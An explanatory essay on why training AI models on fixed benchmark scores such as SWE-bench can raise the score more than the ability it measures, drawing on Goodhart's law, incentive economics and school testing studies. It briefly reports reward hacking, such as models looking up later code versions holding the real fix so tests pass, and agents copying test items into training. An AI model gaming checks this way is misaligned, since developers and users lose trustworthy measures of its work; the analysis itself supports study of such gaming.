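# Training on fixed benchmark scores: why the measured target improves more than what it stands for

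## How a benchmark score becomes a training reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and their training teams work to raise them. But when a model is trained for a score, the score can rise faster than the ability it stands for, and abilities the benchmark leaves out can stay the same or get worse. The size of this gap varies widely, and sometimes the same training improves things that nobody measured.

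To build the programming benchmark SWE-bench, for example, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected the accepted changes that resolved a reported bug or request and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only those in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, a model receives the old code and the written report of the problem, and has to produce a patch. A program applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, scored 1.96%. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists several successors, including SWE-bench Verified,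 a version with more reliable tasks.

The grader is whatever turns an answer into a score. Here it is the program that runs the tests, while in other benchmarks it is a second AI model or a person. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want, which here is good software work. For a typical SWE-bench task, about 50 extra tests check that the patch has not broken something that used to work, so keeping old functions intact is a measured quality, but readability is not. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability as aims that developers have to combine into one number, and a test suite mostly captures correctness.

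### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that whatever the better attempts did becomes more likely. The number that training pushes up is the reward. For bug-fixing tasks, *SWE-World* (2026) gives the usual rule: the reward r is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise. This is SWE-bench's own rule for a single task. Over N tasks with one attempt each,

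score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N,

so the benchmark score is simply the average reward. Turning the measure into a training target takes no extra invention.

The same task and grader can serve for training or for benchmarking, according to interviews that Barber and Denain conducted for the research group Epoch AI with 18 people from AI labs and from the start-ups that sell them training tasks. One start-up employee estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as those for benchmarks. Difficulty matters more in training, because common methods compare a model's attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from the comparison if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

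A reward of 1 doesn't show how the model got the patch to pass. One interviewee described models that looked up later versions of the project, which contained the real fix. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that does not do what the designers wanted.

### Four routes from the score to the model

The most direct route is to train on the benchmark's own items. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, did this with SWE-bench tasks and a model of 14 billion parameters. The early runs collapsed. Later runs were stable, but the model did not learn because it could not fix bugs that span a whole code base. Even training on test items does not guarantee a higher score if the model almost never earns a reward. Test items can also enter training data by accident, because SWE-bench's bug reports and their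 fixes are public. Training on test items, whether deliberate or accidental, is called benchleaking.

A model has overfitted if it gets better at particular test items but not at new ones of the same kind. To catch this, developers need a held-out test, a set of tasks that they don't use for training or selection. So that their benchmark could serve as one, Jimenez and colleagues released a separate training set of 19,000 tasks from 37 projects, none of which are among the 12 in the benchmark.

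Another route is to build tasks that resemble the benchmark, and training on that separate set was an early case. Building such tasks has since grown into an industry. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces the shift from hand-made evaluation sets to training tasks that software generates in bulk. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that SWE-Gym, an early open collection, has 2,438 tasks, and that SWE-smith, whose makers planted bugs in 128 code bases, has 50,000. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers drew on both collections, on tasks from commercial vendors, and on their own tasks, which AI agents had built from real code changes. They also screened the tests, for instance to check whether a correct solution written differently from the original would pass.

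All of this can be done without using a single test item. People call it benchmaxxing when the purpose is to raise scores on one particular benchmark. The label is hard for outsiders to apply, because tasks meant to teach programming may look exactly the same. The practical question is how much work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, an effect called spillover.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then running the lab Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Patel in November 2025 that he found it hard to reconcile models' high scores on difficult evaluations with their mistakes in use. A model might fix one bug, introduce a second, and bring back the first when the user complains. In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he suggested that developers choosing what to train on "take inspiration from the evals". In his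 account, they want the scores to look great at release, so they ask what training would help and build that, probably without meaning any harm. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will likely have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100.

Sutskever offered this as one of two possible explanations, the other being that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, and he was partly repeating what he had heard about other companies. Barber and Denain's interviews partly support it, since tasks based on prominent benchmarks are on the market. But their interviewees also described fast-growing demand for office work such as spreadsheets and expense reports, because customers will pay for it, and that has little to do with copying a benchmark. The conjecture also assumes that models generalise poorly,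 as Sutskever himself said. If practice on look-alike tasks made a model good at programming in general, basing training tasks on the evaluations would be sensible.

A score can also shape a model without serving as a reward. Developers train several versions, with different data or settings, and keep the one that scores best. They may also compare training recipes this way and use the best-scoring one for the next model. Part of the danger is random noise in the scores. Verma mentions a ranking based on 36 test samples whose order changed when the test grew to 500. This is unsurprising because, for a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is about 8 percentage points with 36 tasks and about 2 with 500. Small differences between versions therefore mean very little on the shorter test.

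The newest method is to give an AI agent the entire job of raising the score. Barber and Denain found a mild form of this among the tasks on offer, nanoGPT speedrunning, where the goal is to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The agent edits the training code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Depending on what its developers allow, it can write tasks that resemble the test items, compare dozens of runs, or copy the test items into the training data. The number of attempts used to depend on the research team's patience, but with an agent it is limited mainly by computing power.

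### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Warnings about measures that become targets are much older than these methods. People usually quote them as Goodhart's law, but three different statements go by that name or a similar one.

In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money in the economy, because it had moved in step with incomes and prices. Money can be measured in several ways, and the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures that had become targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway line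 and, by his own account, had only limited observations behind it.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that births follow sales of wedding rings, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs that people can drop, and couples would marry or have children without rings. Chance also plays a part in Goodhart's story. If a country picks the steadiest of several records, some of that steadiness was probably luck and would not have lasted even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

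In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about the statistics that officials use to judge public programmes. He argued that the more a number counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example of police clearance rates (the share of crimes solved) illustrates both effects. Officers can inflate the rate by not recording a complaint until they have solved it. They can also corrupt justice itself by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to many old burglaries, some of which he may not have committed. Campbell also noted that most people found it scandalous when contractors taught pupils the answers to specific test questions, but that people were still debating whether contractors might coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.

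The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student, even if nobody cheats.

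The three remarks apply to SWE-bench in different ways. Under Goodhart's, the tendency of higher-scoring models to be more useful to programmers would weaken when developers train for the score. Campbell's would apply to the work around the score, such as which tasks a training team chooses to build. Strathern's concerns the score as a measuring instrument. Only Campbell's includes the claim that the underlying activity gets worse, and none includes an estimate of the effect's size. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suspected that people had stretched the term "Goodhart's law" until its meaning was unclear.

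### Faster, flat or falling

Much of the confusion is about what happens to the ability that the score is meant to measure. In an invented example, training raises a model's SWE-bench score from 40% to 60%. Experienced engineers separately review the model's patches on new work. Before the training, they accepted 30% of them.

- If they now accept 38%, the score has risen faster than quality. The score flatters the model, but the model is better.
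- If they still accept 30%, quality has stopped rising and the extra training on the score was wasted.
- If they accept 22%, quality has fallen, and the developer would have done better to stop earlier.

Within one training run, the quality that a proxy stands for can rise, level off and then fall, so comparing only the run's start and end may miss a peak. Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where that quality stops improving or gets worse, so the term covers only the flat and falling cases. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

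In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) put similar distinctions into mathematics. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They represent increasing optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. Among the remaining cases, they track the average of G and the correlation between M and G. With no Goodhart effect, the average of G approaches its maximum and the correlation stays positive. In the "benign" case, the average still approaches its maximum, but the correlation falls to zero. In the "weak" case, the average stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum.

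El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, used "weak" for situations in which the correlation vanishes, and described further optimisation there as useless for the goal. The later paper shows that in the benign case it can still help. Among the very best scorers, the score may no longer indicate which is better, while the group as a whole keeps improving as the cutoff score rises. Training for the score may therefore still help even if the top of a leaderboard no longer matches what users prefer. However, these results are about limits, and experiments are needed to determine how close any real training run comes to them.

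### Where the gap comes from

The gap between score and quality has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. One cause is that a team's limited time, or a model's limited capacity, goes more toward what the score rewards and less toward the rest. Economists describe this with a multitask model, in which workers have several duties but their pay depends on only some of them. Another cause is selecting the highest scorer from many candidates. Every score reflects both ability and measurement error, so the highest scorer tends to be one whose error raised its score.

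A model that has seen the fix for a bug can reproduce it without being able to work out the fix for a new bug. A team that tries a hundred versions on the same 500 tasks, and uses each result to guide the next attempt, fits its choices to those tasks even if no model ever trains on them. The grader also has gaps. If no test checks for security holes, a patch that opens one earns the same reward as a patch that doesn't.

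## Why effort moves to the qualities that are measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard multitask model, starting from a dispute about paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to focus on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and thought a flat salary would be better. The model gives the conditions under which the critics would be right.

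### A teacher with two duties

Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. These efforts bring the school a benefit B and the teacher a burden C in time and fatigue. The school cannot see either effort. It has a test score, x = t₁ + noise, but no measure of higher-order thinking, so it pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each point of the score.

The teacher chooses the efforts that make αt₁ − C as large as possible. She raises t₁ until the last unit costs her exactly what it pays, and t₂ until the last unit costs her nothing. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit of each effort, then

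C₁ = α and C₂ = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some of their work, so a teacher will put some effort into teaching higher-order thinking without extra pay and stop when more would become a burden.

Now the school raises the bonus slightly, and t₁ goes up. To keep C₂ at zero, the teacher has to adjust t₂ as well:

change in t₂ = −(C₁₂ / C₂₂) × change in t₁.

C₂₂ is the rate at which teaching higher-order thinking gets more tiring as she does more of it, and it is positive. C₁₂ is how much more work on basic skills changes how tiring it is to teach higher-order thinking. If an hour of drill leaves her with less energy for discussion, C₁₂ is positive, the duties are substitutes, and t₂ falls. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier to prepare, C₁₂ is negative, the duties are complements, and t₂ rises although nobody pays for it.

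The best bonus maximises the joint gain of school and teacher, B − C − ½rσ²α². The last term is the cost of making her pay depend on luck, where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is her aversion to risk. The salary drops out because it only moves money from one to the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of each effort, and C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for basic skills. The denominator grows with the noise in the score, which is the usual reason for keeping bonuses small. The numerator is the value of extra basic skills minus the value of the higher-order thinking that they displace. If both are equally valuable and each extra unit of drill pushes out 0.6 units of discussion, the numerator is 0.4 instead of 1. If drill destroys more value than it adds, the formula gives a negative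 bonus. But a teacher can always lower her pupils' scores without any effort, so in practice the answer is no bonus at all. A perfectly accurate test would not help, because accuracy only affects the denominator. With complements, on the other hand, the case for a bonus is stronger than the basic skills alone would justify.

### When a flat fee is best

In the extreme case, both tasks draw on the same pool of time, so the burden on the worker depends only on total hours. Any bonus for the measured task makes an hour on it worth more to the worker than an hour on the other task, so the worker spends every hour on the measured task.

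Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who is renovating a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care or good advice. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and that for a flat fee the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours and divide them as the owner asks. A bonus for speed then leads the builder to give no attention to care, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for speed is no better, since the builder ignores the deadline and works fewer hours. The flat fee is therefore best, even if the builder does not mind risk at all.

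They used this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify quality and check it. In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) gave the general prediction that complex jobs with many ways to shift effort will have no explicit performance pay.

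The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the builder works only for rewards, a flat fee will produce no work. If care is useful but not essential, a bonus for speed might be worthwhile even if the builder neglects care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer who can divide the tasks freely should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. They conceded that speed and quality in a single piece of work can't always be separated this way. The same is true of correctness and readability in a software patch, since both are qualities of the same code.

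### How closely the measure follows the goal

In the teacher's case, the test was a noisy but unbiased measure of one duty. Many measures also rise for reasons that nobody wants. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) studied contracts that base pay on something other than the employer's real objective. He showed that these contracts generally fall short of the ideal even when the worker doesn't mind risk, and that the best contract depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

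Padding limits how strong a useful incentive can be, as a small example shows. A programmer can raise a score by real work, a, or by padding, p, which together take effort ½a² + ½p². The score is a + p, but only a has any value. With a bonus of b per point, the programmer chooses a = b and p = b. The real work is worth b and the total effort is b², so the net gain is b − b². This peaks at ¼ when b = ½ and falls to zero at b = 1, while the score, 2b, keeps rising. Raising the bonus above ½ is therefore a form of overoptimisation. Without padding, the net gain would be b − ½b², which peaks at ½ when b = 1. When the score counts padding as much as real work, both the best bonus and the gain it yields are therefore half as large.

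### What spillover changes

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. An even split gives √0.5, or about 0.71, for each quality and a total of about 1.41, which is the maximum.

An agent whose reward gives the measured quality a weight of 1.0 and the other only 0.2 will shift effort toward the measured one until a little more effort would produce the same weighted gain on either. This happens when the measured quality has 96% of the effort. The qualities are then 0.98 and 0.20, and their total falls to 1.18. The measured quality has gained 0.27 and the other has lost 0.51. The loss is larger because returns diminish, so the effort that moved had added more to the other quality than it now adds to the measured one. With these weights, total effort would have to grow thirteenfold to bring the other quality back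 to 0.71.

So far, effort on one quality has done nothing for the other. Now suppose that half the effort on the measured quality also counts towards the unmeasured one. If the agent puts all its effort into the measured quality, it scores 1.00 on that quality and √0.5 = 0.71 on the other, for a total of 1.71. No other split gives a higher total, so the same lopsided reward that was harmful before now leads to the best attainable outcome.

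The table varies the share of work on the measured quality that carries over to the other quality. A negative share means that work on the measured quality undoes some of the work on the other.

| Share carried over | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Agent's total | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 1.45 |
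| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

In this example the loss disappears once the share reaches about 0.38. The exact figure depends on the square roots and the equal values, so it is no guide to real training. But the example shows that knowing a reward leaves out an important quality is not enough to tell whether training on it will do harm. That depends on the sign and size of the spillover, which researchers have to measure.

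### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this economics to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compared a reward function to an incomplete contract, which fails to cover some of the circumstances that matter. Designers cannot think of everything, would find it too much work to specify everything, and do not know how to build a reward for some of the things they want. The conflict arises because training pushes an AI system towards the reward as written, rather than because the system brings its own interests to the job as an employee does.

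In their example, designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. The designers may therefore do better to reward speed less strongly than they could, and sometimes they should not reward an easily measured outcome at all.

They also pointed out that law, reputation and ordinary manners fill gaps in human contracts. A person paid per box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract has no clause about vases. A robot rewarded only for boxes has no such incentive. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes this work as mostly a conceptual framework, which is fair, since the work carries over the economists' conclusions without deriving them again for an AI system.

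*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever, and each has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving the proxy as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little more and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. They note that this may not be a bad outcome, because the minimum may be high enough.

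A further theorem gives the condition under which optimising the proxy eventually drives utility, meaning how good the world is for the person, down to any given level, however low, provided the floor is low enough. Roughly, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be bounded, so that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. This is the case, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute takes the same amount of resources but adds less value than the last. The condition is also necessary. If two attributes always trade one for one in both resources and value, moving everything from one to the other leaves the person no worse off.

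The paper's example shows how much the loss of utility depends on how low an unmeasured attribute can go. A recommender system has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and utility is their sum. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy made of only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level, but does not collapse, because the system gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero. In software, unreadable code may be tolerable even at its worst, but a security hole can do more harm than the whole program is worth.

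Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that changing the proxy over time can prevent the decline. At each step, the person chooses the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and the robot works on those briefly. If the robot moves slowly enough and wastes nothing, every step is an improvement until the most valuable attribute outside the proxy is worth as much as those in it. If the robot can also hold all unmentioned attributes constant, a proxy that combines the most and least valuable attributes leads to the best possible state. If the robot might waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The scheme also requires the person to know at every step how much each attribute matters, including those the reward leaves out.

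### An index of distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go back to the division of effort and apply it to current AI systems. They state five axioms:

- Quality has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- Its resources are finite.
- The number of dimensions grows faster than the number of tools that the agent can use, because tools interact.

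Each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. If wᵢ is the true value of quality i and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the quality were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ when the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)wᵢ when it does not. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than goals the agent has already absorbed. With λ = 0.8 and all values and weights equal to 1, the agent treats a covered quality as worth 1.0 and an uncovered one as worth 0.2, as in the worked example.

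Their main proposition is that qualities outside the evaluation never get more than the ideal amount of effort, and get strictly less whenever every quality receives some effort, so total value falls short of the ideal. To predict where the distortion will appear, they divide the agent's weight for each quality by its true value. This distortion index is Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for measured qualities and 1 − λ for the others. If human raters prefer longer answers but users want short ones, length has a high index and the model will probably be long-winded. Developers could calculate these indices before release if they can put numbers on what users value.

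The ranking is useful, but only the ratios between indices matter, because the agent uses its whole budget anyway. The corollary that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1 is therefore too strong. If the measured quality in the worked example has an index of 0.9 instead of 1.0, it still gets 95% of the effort, when the ideal is 50%.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. They argue that having a grader score the whole result at once wouldn't solve this, because one number covers only one dimension. But the agent's choice depends on which qualities affect the score, and by how much. In the worked example, a single score equal to the sum of the two qualities would lead the agent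 to the even split.

The proposition also requires each quality to have its own separate effort, an assumption that is not among the five axioms. Wang and Huang acknowledge that qualities may improve together, and say that this weakens the distortion without removing it unless the overlap is perfect. But in the worked example, an overlap of one half is enough to remove it. They leave experiments to future work. Their proof covers only the neglect of unmeasured qualities, so reward hacking in the narrower sense, such as looking up the real fix for a bug, needs a different explanation.

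### What a neural network has to divide

For a neural network, the closest equivalents to the hours a teacher divides among her tasks are the training signal, the network's capacity, and the computation it uses to produce an answer, but not all of them behave like hours.

The training signal is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would reduce the error fastest. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated puzzles, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer puzzle only when it had nearly finished learning the common one, yet the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times. They attribute this to some training methods mostly using the sign of each component of the gradient, so that the skill with the larger gradient determines nearly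 every step. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient shrinks and the other skill's gradient determines the steps instead. Under plain gradient descent, which uses the full gradient, learning one skill in their simplified model did not slow the learning of the other.

This competition is milder than the teacher's, because it delays a skill without permanently holding it back. But this applies only to skills that the training objective includes. A quality with no reward has no gradient of its own, so it changes only as a side effect of learning other things. If skills occupy separate directions in the weights, there are no side effects and the quality stays the same. When there are more skills than directions, they have to overlap, and the side effects can improve the quality or make it worse.

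Capacity is more like the economists' budget. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a toy network with fewer neurons than features to represent. The best solution divides capacity so that a little more would reduce the error by the same amount whichever feature received it, the same condition that determines the agent's effort in the worked example. The most important features get a full dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the network gives no capacity to the least important ones.

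A model's capacity can grow, unlike the hours in a teacher's day. In the small networks of *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024), two tasks kept the same ratio of neurons as the network grew, so both gained neurons. The split seems less regular in language models. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) models each domain's effective parameters as a constrained allocation that shifts with the training data and the size of the model.

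The assumption that each quality is produced separately is the weaker one. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) examined two image-analysis networks that had learned several tasks at once, and found that the tasks shared most of the capacity. When tasks share capacity, training on one is likely to affect the others, but sharing alone doesn't show whether an update will improve the shared parts or make them worse for the other tasks.

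A model has limited computation for each answer if developers cap the answer's length or the number of tool calls. An agent that uses its last calls to get the tests to pass has none left for a security check. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) assumes a similar limit, with an AI agent dividing a fixed capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. Other qualities need almost no extra computation. A clear variable name takes about as much computation as an obscure one, so limited computation doesn't explain why a model writes bad names.

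Leaving a flawed score out of training is roughly like paying the builder a flat fee. The model keeps the habits it learned from human writing, much as the builder still takes care. But this only works if those habits are already good. A model that cannot yet do the task still needs some training signal to learn it.

The economic model applies most directly to developers. A lab has limited engineers, computing power and budget for training tasks, so if customers compare labs by a benchmark, working on readable code takes time away from raising the score. Developers are people responding to incentives, so the record of what teachers, doctors and factory workers did under similar schemes is direct evidence.

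## What happened when teachers, doctors and factory workers were paid by the measure

Schemes that pay or punish people by a score usually raise the score. To find out what else changed, researchers need a second measurement that carries no reward or penalty. Schools are a good place to find one, because pupils sit several tests and often only one of them has consequences for their teachers.

### An old test brought back

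In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large, poor school district in an American city. The district used a commercial multiple-choice exam (Test C) until 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). The district published each school's results, so staff had good reason to raise them. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade and each tenth of a point is about a month of schooling.

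In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986, 3.7 on Test B in its first year, and 4.3 on Test B by 1990. But the 1990 pupils scored only about 3.8 on Test C, or 3.7 by more recent national norms. That was average, although they were six months ahead of the average on Test B, which their teachers were preparing them for.

To check whether children had simply tried less hard on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave another group a second version of Test B, with the same kinds of questions but different items. The scores were within a month of those on the district's own version. Low effort and memorised questions therefore can't explain much of the gap, although having just taken the real test may have helped pupils a little. The most likely explanation is that teachers had concentrated on the particular content and style of Test B. A further group took a test that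 covered the same mathematics but included open-ended questions. They scored 15 percentile points lower than on Test B, even after the researchers used results from other districts to adjust for the harder format.

The reading results were less consistent. Pupils scored about four months lower on the old test than pupils had in 1986, but the median school scored no lower on it than on Test B. Reading scores on Test B had barely risen since 1987, so there was little score inflation to detect.

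*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the study's district and tests are unidentified. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and another district had pulled out weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised. The objection is fair, since nobody can check the result in the same schools. But researchers found similar gaps in places they did name.

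### Texas and Chicago

In the 1990s Texas pupils had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the scores counted in teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes affected their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the rise with Texas pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test given to a sample of pupils across the country, with no consequences for anyone. It expressed each gain in standard deviations; a gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

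Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texan scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 over four years, clearly more than elsewhere but much less than on the state test. The gap between black and white pupils narrowed quickly on the state test but widened slightly on the national one.

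Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. School averages on these three tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88) but hardly at all with averages on the state tests (−0.07 to 0.21). Individual pupils' scores on the state tests, however, correlated moderately with their scores on the other three. One possible reason is that some schools coached pupils for the state tests much more than others did, which would distort comparisons between schools more than comparisons between classmates. The 20 schools came from one part of the state and were not a representative sample, so Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise.

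A few months earlier, another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had praised Texas for its gains on the national test. The two reports are compatible if Texan pupils were doing well for their circumstances and the state test greatly exaggerated their improvement, though Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described the reports as seemingly contradictory.

In 1996–97, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and staff at those schools risked losing their jobs. The city also required pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Both policies used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) found that by 2000, mathematics scores on the test were about 0.30 standard deviations above the level predicted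 from earlier trends, and reading scores were about 0.20 above. Other large cities in the region had no such rise.

Pupils also took a state exam that did not count towards the policy. Their scores on it kept rising, but no faster than before. Jacob estimated that the policy slightly lowered state exam scores, after allowing for earlier trends and comparing Chicago with other Illinois cities. But schools had been under pressure over the state exam a few years earlier, when Chicago gave little weight to the Iowa test, so they may have moved their coaching from the state exam to the Iowa test.

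The answers to individual questions show where the gains came from. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills such as arithmetic, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones such as estimation and word problems. In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but much more on questions near the end of the exam (6.7 points) than near the beginning (3.6 points). Jacob attributes this difference to pupils concentrating for longer. Extra guessing could account for at most 10% to 15% of the gains.

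Schools also changed who took the test. The share of pupils in special education, whose scores often did not count, rose by 1 to 3 percentage points, mostly in the weakest schools. They also held back more pupils in grades where the policy did not require it, which gave weaker pupils another year to prepare. By 1997 the share held back had risen by a third in first grade, doubled in second grade, and reached two and a half to three times its earlier level in grades four, five and seven. Scores in science and social studies, which had no consequences attached, also rose after the policy began, but only a quarter to a half as much as scores in reading and mathematics.

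The federal law No Child Left Behind later spread this kind of pressure to schools across the United States. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, a study of nationally representative samples found that the pressure had neutral or positive effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and their scores on low-stakes exams in reading, mathematics and science. In grades where the tests counted, teachers without tenure worked longer hours than their peers. Total effort is usually fixed in the theory about dividing effort, but here it seems to have grown.

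### Prizes in Kenya and bonuses in India

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on a trial that assigned schools to the policy at random, which none of the studies above could do. A Dutch charity chose 50 out of 100 struggling Kenyan primary schools by lot and offered their teachers prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. The prizes went to schools whose pupils in grades 4 to 8 scored highest, or improved most, on the government's district exams.

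To stop schools from discouraging weak pupils from taking exams, the charity gave a very low score to any pupil who missed one. On most exams this score was 15 out of 100, while guessing would earn about 25. A teacher could therefore raise the school's result by getting a pupil into the exam room, even if the pupil had learned nothing.

By the second year, the score on the prize formula was 0.215 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the others. About two-thirds of this came from more pupils taking the exams, and the rest from higher marks. Marks on the government exams were about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The charity also gave its own exam, which did not affect the prizes and mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. The effect on that exam was close to zero. The samples were too small to establish that the effects on the two exams differed. But on the charity's English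 exam, the prize schools' advantage was larger on multiple-choice questions, the format of nearly all the government exams.

Teachers were absent about 20% of the time, and the prizes made no measurable difference to this. Pupils reported no increase in homework, although three-quarters of the teachers said they had set more. Exam preparation outside normal lessons did increase. Glewwe and colleagues found no evidence of harm, as drop-out rates did not change and scores on the charity's exam did not fall. The advantage on the formula disappeared after the prizes ended.

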